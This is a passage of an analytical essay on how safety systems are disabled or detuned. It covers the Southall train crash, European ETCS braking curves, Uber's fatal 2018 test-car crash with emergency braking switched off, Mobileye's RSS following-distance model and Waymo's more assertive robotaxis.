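Evans cites three British studies that asked people whether preventing a death in a large accident is worth more than preventing one in an ordinary accident, and none found grounds for a premium. Riddington and colleagues cite less direct evidence, research which suggests that people particularly want to avoid disasters and risks they cannot control. The risk of catastrophe therefore does not justify fitting ATP everywhere, though it does strengthen the case for fitting it on a few busy lines. Mawhinney's answer had left that option open, but the railways had not acted on it by 1999.

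### Southall

On 19 September 1997, two years before Ladbroke Grove, a high-speed train from Swansea to Paddington passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people. The line and the high-speed train were both part of the Great Western pilot, so the cost of fitting ATP more widely did not cause this accident.

John Uff, who led the public inquiry, found that the train's ATP worked but nobody had switched it on. Neither of the two drivers who had shared the journey was currently qualified to use it. The rules also forbade switching it on partway through a journey, so a qualified driver who joined the train later could not have used it either. These rules presumably existed to keep people from operating unfamiliar equipment, but they left an unqualified driver with less protection than a qualified one.

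The older warning system was not working either. A fault in it had kept the brakes on, so staff had isolated it to let the train run. No horn sounded when the driver passed the caution signals before Southall, and he braked only when he saw the red signal, much too late.

These two failures had different causes. Isolating the AWS resembles the bypassing at Bayer's plant, because people disabled a safeguard that was stopping their work. The AWS was faulty, so isolating it was a reasonable way to move the train, but the train then kept running in passenger service without it. The ATP lapsed because the operator had treated it as a trial and had not made sure that enough drivers could use it. Nobody had decided to abandon it, or disabled it for slowing the train or braking needlessly.

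### The stopgap that stayed

The Southall crash quickly changed this on the Great Western. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, a summary of a later inquiry, says the crash provided the incentive to bring the pilot into full operation. The inquiry also found little evidence of long-term planning in two decades of decisions about train protection.

The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required ATP where it was reasonably practicable, and TPWS elsewhere, by the end of 2003. Railway Gazette reported that Railtrack already planned to install TPWS at 12,000 critical signals and dangerous speed restrictions by the end of 2002. TPWS was installed in 2002 and 2003. Evans found no fatal accidents from then until early 2012 that ATP would have prevented, so the cheaper system did most of what its supporters had promised.

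After the two crashes, Lord Cullen and Uff held a joint inquiry into train protection. According to ORR, Britain's rail regulator, they expected TPWS to serve for no more than ten years, until a European form of ATP arrived. They called for full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. The industry replied in 2002 that an accelerated programme would cost £75 million per life saved. The figure was high partly because TPWS would already prevent most of the accidents, so full ATP would save few more lives. The industry also argued that rushing the work would push passengers onto the more dangerous roads and increase deaths overall. Evans and a colleague later examined a similar argument, that higher fares to pay for ATP would drive people into cars, and found that overall safety would change little. The government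 accepted the industry's case.

TPWS still protects most of the network, well past the ten years its sponsors had in mind, while the European system runs on only a few routes. Chiltern Railways plans to remove its ageing ATP. If TPWS alone takes over there, this will be a replacement in the sense used here, because TPWS checks speed only at certain points, while ATP checks it continuously.

Train crews can also disable TPWS, as they could the equipment at Southall. In March 2015 the crew of the steam locomotive *Tangmere* isolated the AWS to override an automatic brake application, which disabled the TPWS as well. The train then ran past a red signal at Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire, and nothing on board stopped it. Nobody was hurt.

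### Tuning the European braking curve

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the form of ATP that Cullen and Uff were waiting for. Its onboard equipment must not miss a necessary brake command more than about once in a billion hours. That figure excludes the brakes themselves, which may be weaker than the computer assumes. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how railways allow for this.

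For trains with a fixed set of coaches, the computer starts with the deceleration that the emergency brakes should deliver and reduces it:

safe deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × [K_wet + w(1 − K_wet)]

K_dry allows for brakes that perform below average on dry rails, and K_wet allows for the grip lost on wet rails. The train's operator supplies both factors. The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, selects the confidence level that determines which value of K_dry applies. It also sets w, from 0 (assume wet rails) to 1 (ignore the loss of grip).

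In the agency's example of a high-speed train, the confidence level is 99.9999999%, so only one emergency stop in a billion on dry rails should fall short of the assumed deceleration. This gives a K_dry of about 0.8. With K_wet at 0.893 and w at 0, the computer's calculation uses only about 71% of the nominal deceleration. Since stopping distance is inversely proportional to deceleration, the calculated emergency braking distance on level track is about 40% longer.

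Further allowances cover the slope, errors in measuring speed, the time the brakes take to build up, and 13 seconds for the driver to respond to prompts. At 300 km/h on a slight downhill, the first prompt to brake comes 7.5 km, or 90 seconds at full speed, before the stopping point. The agency calls this distance a major contributor to headway, the gap that a railway must leave between trains. The loss of capacity varies with the signalling and the mix of traffic, but if trains run every two minutes, adding eight seconds between them reduces the hourly total from 30 to 28. The industry's 2002 report to the British government found that a simpler version of ETCS would restrict capacity too much, while a more advanced one might increase it.

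Detuning can be as simple as changing w. Raising w from 0 to 1 shortens the emergency braking distance in the example by about 11%. As with the cart's braking setting, this is justified only if the rails offer more grip than the reference value.

The infrastructure manager has more freedom with trains whose make-up changes from day to day, such as many freight trains. The driver enters a single percentage for braking power, the computer converts it to a deceleration, and the manager's own correction factors adjust that figure. The agency describes these as "tuning factors" that let managers fit the curves to the existing signalling. It also acknowledges that nobody has quantified how reliable the resulting curve is, and that reliability may vary between types of train. Railways could not agree on default values. In the agency's example of a three-coach train at 160 km/h, this method gives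 a total distance of 2,464 metres, against 2,107 metres with the train's own braking data. Loose assurance can therefore reduce capacity as well as save it, as the arbitrary speed limit did for the cart.

Drivers also add their own margins. Saoulidis (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Comfort Braking Curve in European Train Control System*, studied drivers in the Netherlands, where ETCS covers about 10% of the network. They departed from the recommended curve, coasted before braking and left room for surprises, which wasted track capacity. Saoulidis proposed a gentler curve with a deceleration of 0.5 to 0.6 m/s², at which a train travelling at 160 km/h needs about 1.8 km to stop. In simulations, this curve still fitted the timetable. The capacity railways lose in practice therefore depends partly on how drivers respond to the curve, so loosening its settings may recover less than the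 formula suggests.

Near a stopping point, the curve can also interfere with trains that are already braking properly. *ETCS Braking curves*, by the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, describes a train that is slowing steadily and would stop about 30 metres short of its target. ETCS may brake it anyway, because its calculation gives too little weight to the braking already under way. This matters when a platform or siding ends close to the stopping point. To get round the problem, railways set a release speed, a low fixed speed at which the train may finish its approach under looser supervision, or drivers use an override. Both make the driver more responsible for stopping. AŽD proposes that the computer account properly for the measured deceleration, which would let trains come closer without either workaround. AŽD has a commercial interest in the change, but the proposal addresses the reason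 for the workarounds, much as a setup mode does on a factory machine. The European specifications published in 2023 kept the existing calculation.

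## Uber's test car in 2018: emergency braking switched off and delayed

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and an Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. It had a working safety system that switched off automatically whenever the computer drove. The train at Southall two decades earlier also had a working safety system, which nobody had switched on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the Uber case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main account of what happened.

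### Two separate decisions about braking

The Volvo left the factory with automatic emergency braking, a safety filter for human drivers. The system warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react, and this version could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The United States did not require such systems to meet a safety standard, and the NTSB cites test results as evidence for Volvo's system. In one European consumer test, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided hitting an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph.

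Uber's system disengaged Volvo's emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Conflicts like this can arise whenever engineers put two safety systems on one machine. For example, one system might steer around a cyclist while the other brakes hard, and nobody has checked whether that combination is safe, even if each response might be safe alone.

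The other decision was to delay emergency braking in Uber's own software. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit makes the brakes come on gradually. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car gave no audible alert. If the hazard remained, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision entirely. If it would not, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently.

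Uber said it suppressed braking because the software might detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres for no reason. But the suppression also prevented hard braking in most real emergencies. If a car must brake at more than 7 m/s² to avoid a stationary obstacle, it will have to brake even harder after another second at the same speed. The software could therefore brake after the pause only if the obstacle had moved or the first assessment had been wrong. Otherwise it depended on the operator.

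Early news reports conflated the two decisions. Fortune (2018), covering the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report links that worry to Uber's own software and attributes the disabling of Volvo's system to its incompatibility with Uber's. Only the limits on Uber's own braking therefore involve false alarms, and they are closer to detuning than disabling Volvo's system was.

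### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The table is based on data that Uber gave the NTSB.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
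| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
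| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car lost a few miles per hour near the end only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions and predicted its path from the new label alone. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it tracked the person continuously as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside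 crosswalks.

The car had therefore lost much of its chance to stop before the braking rules applied. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was about 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. A steady deceleration of about 3 m/s², well within Uber's limits, would have stopped it in time. Instead, the software made wrong predictions until the car was too close to stop within those limits.

### What the limits cost

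The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. The figures below are idealised estimates made for this comparison from speeds the NTSB published. They assume that the car is travelling at 43 mph, the brakes respond instantly, and the pedestrian is still in the way when the car arrives.

| Braking from 43 mph | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 22 metres |
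|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once (about what the tyres and road allowed) | 20.5 m | 0 |
| 7 m/s² at once | 26 m | 17.5 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 23 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 39 m | 35 mph |
| What happened | | 39 mph |

The first row is optimistic, because the car would travel nearly two metres during a delay of only a tenth of a second, which would remove the margin. Still, the table suggests that the jerk limit weakened the braking more than the cap on deceleration did. At 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car would have reached Herzberg before then. Removing the one-second suppression while keeping both limits would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph.

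Uber's limits nearly doubled the car's stopping distance, so it needed to start braking much earlier, like the cart with only a gentle fallback. Instead, Uber's software made no attempt at emergency braking once a collision was unavoidable within those limits. When the suppression ended, the car was about 3.5 metres from impact, and even braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have slowed it by only about 3 mph.

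An outside estimate gives similar results. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes a Dr Humphreys, who calculated that braking for the last 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph and given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. His figure assumes only 1.3 seconds of braking, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so the car would have slowed further before reaching her and given her slightly longer to get out of the way.

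Volvo's own system might have done better still. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about the pedestrian feature's 43 mph limit, and the feature could reduce speed by at most 28 mph according to the NTSB, so a cut to below 10 mph looks optimistic. Independent tests also suggest that the system would have helped. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

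### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the self-driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

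The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying close attention to a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency did not mention the braking rules in its probable-cause statement, but it found separately that they and the loss of Volvo's system increased the risk of testing on public roads.

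Uber had reason to know that its human operators were an unreliable fallback. Its rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, even though it seldom reviewed footage from the cameras inside its cars. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the self-driving unit had a technical system-safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

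Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record problems. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. According to Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails, engineers turned off the software's emergency manoeuvres that November. If that date is right, Uber made the car depend more on its operator within about two months of removing the second person.

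### Whether the original reasons held up

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed both earlier decisions. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while the computer drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies had agreed which system's command would take priority when. The conflict between the systems had therefore been real but solvable. Before the crash, Uber had avoided that work by switching off Volvo's system, and the NTSB found that Uber's own collision avoidance was in some respects worse than the system it replaced.

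Uber also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision, not prevent it. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased at speeds up to 25 mph, and that the car did not brake hard for nonexistent emergencies more often than before.

This weakens the case for suppression but does not show that the original fear was baseless. The test cars had previously driven at up to 45 mph. At 25 mph, even the old limits would let a car stop in about 16 metres, compared with 39 metres at 43 mph, so many fewer situations count as emergencies. Uber had also improved the software that predicts where objects will go, so that it kept an object's previous positions when the label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg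 as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking early enough to avoid her. Better predictions should also reduce false alarms, so we cannot tell from Uber's statement how often the March 2018 software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

In an email seen by Business Insider, the engineers who turned off the emergency manoeuvres argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. The fleet's record gives this some support. According to the NTSB, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving the test cars in autonomous mode before Tempe, though its figures do not show how many followed hard braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing emergency braking could be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected to combining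 that pause with a design that did not use emergency braking when it could only reduce the force of a crash.

Passenger comfort may also have played a part. Two days before the engineers' email, a product document had set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a demonstration at the end of the year. Managers were also preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive. Citing employees and internal documents, Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that a wish to impress him partly motivated the decision to turn off emergency braking. The timing is consistent with this account, but also with the engineers' explanation, and gentler braking would have served both purposes. A few weeks later the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

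Uber removed the one-second pause in stages, first shortening it and testing the effect, then eliminating it. Before the crash, Uber could have run the same kind of test on a closed track to find out how many false alarms the full second was preventing. Employees told Business Insider that track testing at the time was disorganised, with each team doing it in its own way and nobody in charge overall.

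## Mobileye's proved safe following distance and the numbers put into it

Uber limited how hard its test cars could brake, but nothing in the design ensured that they would start braking early enough to stop within those limits. In the year before the Tempe crash, researchers at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance and self-driving company, had published a model that ties how hard a car can brake to how early it must start braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for planning a car's movements, and proved that cars do not collide if they all follow the rules.

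They wanted a proof because road testing cannot establish that a car is safe enough. People drive about a million hours for each fatal accident, and the three researchers expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start over after every change to the planning software. Luck can also mislead testers, since a car that causes one fatal crash per million hours on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a million hours without any.

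### Five rules and a proper response

RSS turns five pieces of ordinary driving advice into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The model defines a safe distance along the road and another sideways. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if both distances are too short, so cars travelling side by side in their own lanes don't count as being in danger. In a dangerous situation, each car must make a "proper response". If one car has come too close behind another, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a set rate during a short response time. It must then brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If two cars side by side have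 drifted together, both must stop moving sideways.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS can serve as a safety filter, with the proper response as its fallback. Someone has to write and prove a rule for each of a great many kinds of scene. Where no rule exists, the main controller runs without this protection.

The central theorem is that no cars collide on a road with parallel lanes if every car always makes the proper response. The argument resembles the one for the cart. A collision can happen only in a dangerous situation, every dangerous situation starts from a safe one, and the safe distance is long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The paper extends the definitions to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users.

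The theorem covers driving decisions, but not brake failures, missed detections or drivers who ignore the rules. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the drivers beside it from steering into it, and RSS only establishes that those drivers would be responsible.

Assigning responsibility this way also helps avoid the freezing robot problem, because it limits what the car has to allow for. For a person standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so the car only has to be able to stop outside a 50 cm circle around them. If someone is waiting at a red light to cross, the car may carry on at normal speed. If that person steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible. The specification is therefore weaker than "no collisions", which a passenger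 or pedestrian might not realise.

### The gap formula

Suppose a car travelling at speed v follows another travelling at speed v_f in the same direction. RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b_min is the least braking it then applies, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the cart's stopping distance again, at the slightly higher speed the car may have reached by then. The last term is the front car's own stopping distance, which the rear car can count on because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

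In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the gap prevents collisions and that, with any smaller gap, the worst behaviour the four numbers allow ends in a crash. An engineer who wants a shorter gap for a car that responds only by braking therefore has to change the numbers. Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways rule for future work, and their model of motion omits tyre friction.

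The table shows how changing the numbers affects the safe following distance when both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph). Accelerations are in m/s², and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Setting | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 | 103 m | 3.4 |
| Response time ρ cut to 0.5 s | 79 m | 2.6 |
| Acceleration a cut to 1 | 75 m | 2.5 |
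| Own braking b_min raised to 6 | 36 m | 1.2 |

The two-second rule taught to human drivers would give 60 m. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour with the first setting and 2,600 with the last, a difference large enough to matter to firms that run fleets and to the cities they operate in.

The theorem holds for every row. A company could switch from the first row's values to the last row's, keep the same verified code, and still truthfully say that its cars maintain a mathematically proved safe distance. This is detuning, as with the cart's assumed braking, except that RSS has four assumed numbers that can be changed this way.

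Some of these changes may be well founded, since engineers can measure how quickly a computer reacts and software can cap the car's acceleration. Braking makes the largest difference in the table, but the meaning of b_min is less settled. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes it as the least braking the car is capable of. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 means an occasional rougher stop if it is a comfort limit, but if it describes what the brakes, tyres and road can do, the new value could be wrong.

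Suppose a car keeps the 36-metre gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a slippery patch. If it is accelerating when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the front car at about 39 mph. A car using the first setting would stop just in time, because that setting's gap is calculated for braking at only 4 m/s².

The longer gap also leaves more room for error in the assumption about how hard the front car can brake. If that car brakes at 9.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car using the first setting can still avoid it by braking at about 4.4, which is easy on a dry road. With the last setting, it needs to brake at 6.9. The theorem no longer guarantees safety in either case, but the first setting leaves the rear car much more braking in reserve.

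### Ice, slopes and other people's brakes

Koopman and colleagues examined how well anyone can know these numbers on a real road. They found that allowing for the worst conditions could make a car drive so cautiously that nobody would want to use it. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, one of Koopman's coauthors.

They calculated gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres for two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), depending on the assumed ranges of braking ability. In fairly ordinary conditions, with the rear car able to brake at 0.6 g or more (one g is 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at up to 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. It is 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake.

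Conditions other than ice can also reduce how hard a car can brake. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and in a bend the tyres use some of their grip for turning. Worn tyres, hot brakes or a splash of water can weaken the rear car's braking without warning. Two cars on the same snowy road may also have different grip, because the front car's wheels can run in a cleared track while the rear car's run on ice beside it.

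How hard the front car can brake is even harder to know, because it belongs to a stranger who may have fitted better tyres. Koopman and colleagues say that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g, but that some on public roads probably can. Both settings in the table above assume a maximum of 8 m/s², or about 0.8 g, for the front car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) themselves mention automatic braking systems that reach 1.5 g in *Vision Zero*.

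No following distance is safe in every situation. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the car behind it at the bottom.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. Take two cars at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 and a = 2 as before, but let the front car brake at no more than 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8. The formula gives a gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the rear car first gains 7.5 metres on the front car, so they collide if the gap is any smaller than that. The published proofs assume that b_min is smaller than b_max, so they are still valid. But the formula still returns a number when a programmer breaks that assumption, for example by entering the braking values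 for a sports car following a lorry. They supply a second formula for this case.

For the larger problem, they propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as dry flat road or icy hill, and proving a safe gap for each. The car then estimates which region it is in from the weather, maps and what its sensors have detected so far. It can follow closely on a dry day, and drop back near a bridge in freezing weather before it has detected any ice. Loosening a setting this way is justified because evidence about the road supports each change. The uncertainty is now in the choice of region, and if the car wrongly judges the road to be dry, the proved gap it keeps will be much too short.

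### Mobileye's case for explicit numbers

Mobileye's researchers anticipated part of this objection. They wrote in their 2017 paper that choosing the parameters involves a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If a car assumes that the one in front could stop instantly, it must treat every car ahead as stationary, which at 30 m/s would lengthen the first gap in the table from 103 to 159 metres. They concluded that regulators should set reasonable values.

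Weast (2020) gives the fullest reply in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a year after he co-wrote the objection. He argues that a car that had to guarantee it would never hit the one in front, anywhere, would have to assume that every vehicle could brake as hard as a race car. It would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. Human drivers often follow too closely to be sure of stopping, and they usually don't crash. Weast therefore wants self-driving cars to make "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions, with numbers tuned to what each society expects.

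Mobileye also argues that a proved boundary lets a car drive more boldly. Its *RSS Explained* (2019) says RSS permits "cautious but assertive" manoeuvres that an overcautious AI planner would reject. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS as permission to drive assertively combined with an obligation not to drive aggressively, and notes that what counts as assertive or aggressive depends on the society. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says the model is meant partly to start a discussion among companies, regulators and the public.

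Much of this is persuasive. Every car relies on some assumption about the car in front, and people can challenge a written number more easily than an assumption implicit in a neural network. But the company has to publish the number first, and public debate matters only if someone outside the company can change it. European railways split the power to change such numbers between the train's operator and the track's manager, but RSS has no such division. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS software, describes the values as suggestions that can change at any time.

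### Fitting the numbers to human driving

Hasuo quotes one set of values from a study that calibrated RSS on recorded traffic: ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8. At 30 m/s these give a gap of 70 metres, or 2.3 seconds. They differ from the first setting in the table only in the response time, which shows that a faster response shortens the gap considerably even with gentle braking. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli, Weast and colleagues, develops another way to fit the parameters to recorded driving.

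Studies that compare RSS with real traffic tend to find it too cautious. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tested the original rule and a modified one on 6,146 car-following episodes from Shanghai motorways, including 223 safety-critical events. A related study, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), calls the original "overly conservative" and modifies it to shorten the gap without making it less safe. Ahn and Kim (2022), in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, found that RSS could affect traffic flow because it sets a larger gap than safety requires.

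That last finding is consistent with Strauss and Mitsch's proof that no smaller gap is safe. The proof allows for the worst behaviour the parameters permit, while a traffic study compares the gap with what drivers in the recordings needed. Drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, so a much shorter gap will look safe in nearly all the data. Fitting RSS to the gaps people leave therefore risks copying the chances they take, which the model was meant to improve on.

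Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, makes the opposite criticism, that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human drivers. Both criticisms can be right, because RSS may leave more space than necessary behind a careful driver and still not guarantee safety against a reckless one.

### Who adopted it

Koopman and colleagues report that by 2019 RSS was running in Mobileye's fleet of self-driving test cars, which the company drove in Jerusalem. Mobileye also proposed a version for ordinary cars with human drivers. The *Vision Zero* paper explains that carmakers tune emergency braking to act very late to avoid false alarms, because a sudden hard stop is frightening and may cause a rear-end crash. A system that waits until two seconds before impact would let a car at 10 m/s follow 3 cm behind another at 9.99 m/s, because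 the gap closes at 1 cm/s and impact is still three seconds away.

The proposed alternative, automatic preventive braking, brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. It limits jerk, as Uber's software did, but its safe distance includes the extra room that gentle braking needs. A false alarm then causes a mild slowdown, so engineers can let the system act more often. Mobileye's researchers estimated that it could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but they assumed that it fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations. Drivers could also switch it off.

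There is less evidence that other companies use RSS, and much of it comes from Mobileye. In 2019 Mobileye reported that Baidu had adopted RSS in Apollo, its self-driving platform, and that the French supplier Valeo was contributing to research on it. Adding RSS to a software platform does not show that it governs cars carrying passengers, or which numbers those cars use. Waymo and Tesla, whose changes in driving style are discussed next, built their own driving software, so those changes do not show that either company abandoned RSS.

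Standards bodies adopted the idea more readily than the values. Mobileye lists a Chinese industry standard from 2019 that uses RSS to define safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a broader standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. The 2017 paper had called for someone to fix the values, but IEEE 2846 leaves them to developers. It also does not require developers to use RSS.

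*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) extends RSS to a car that can hand its trajectory planning, the moment-to-moment planning of its motion, to a remote computer over a wireless link. This saves energy and computing power on board but lengthens the response time. With the first setting in the table, each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 5 metres to the required gap. The software therefore uses the car's actual response time in the formula. If the current gap is unsafe with the slower remote response, the car prepares to take the planning back, and does so before the gap becomes unsafe for its own, faster computer. The researchers tested this in simulation and in their own car at Ulm University.

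## Waymo and Tesla: cautious driving software made more assertive

Neither Waymo nor Tesla has a proof that its cars drive safely. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. According to its safety page, it judges their readiness with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Tesla sells software that steers and brakes while the car's owner supervises. Both companies made their software less cautious after releasing it. These cases show why a firm loosens a cautious controller and how a regulator can tighten it again, but they can't show how firms treat controllers that have been proven safe.

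### Why Waymo wanted less polite cars

For years Waymo's cars in San Francisco let other drivers in and waited for everyone else at stop signs. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", in the words of Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management. Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

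Riders' accounts support him. One frequent passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown. She said one had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks the cars handle as well as an Uber driver's car, though they sometimes pass other vehicles closer than a person would.

Ludwick gives the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line but also forbids obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round the truck, as most people would. Like the setup mode on a factory machine, this gives the controller a permitted way to do a job that its old rules blocked. Other changes people noticed look more like a loss of safety margin. A pedestrian described a Waymo that started to accelerate as soon as he was clear of its front. Bindley also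 describes a car that changed lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

Ludwick gave no figures for following gaps, waiting times or passing distances, so outsiders cannot tell how much margin Waymo gave up. If a company used RSS, Mobileye's proved rule for safe following distance, outsiders could at least ask which of the rule's parameters it had changed.

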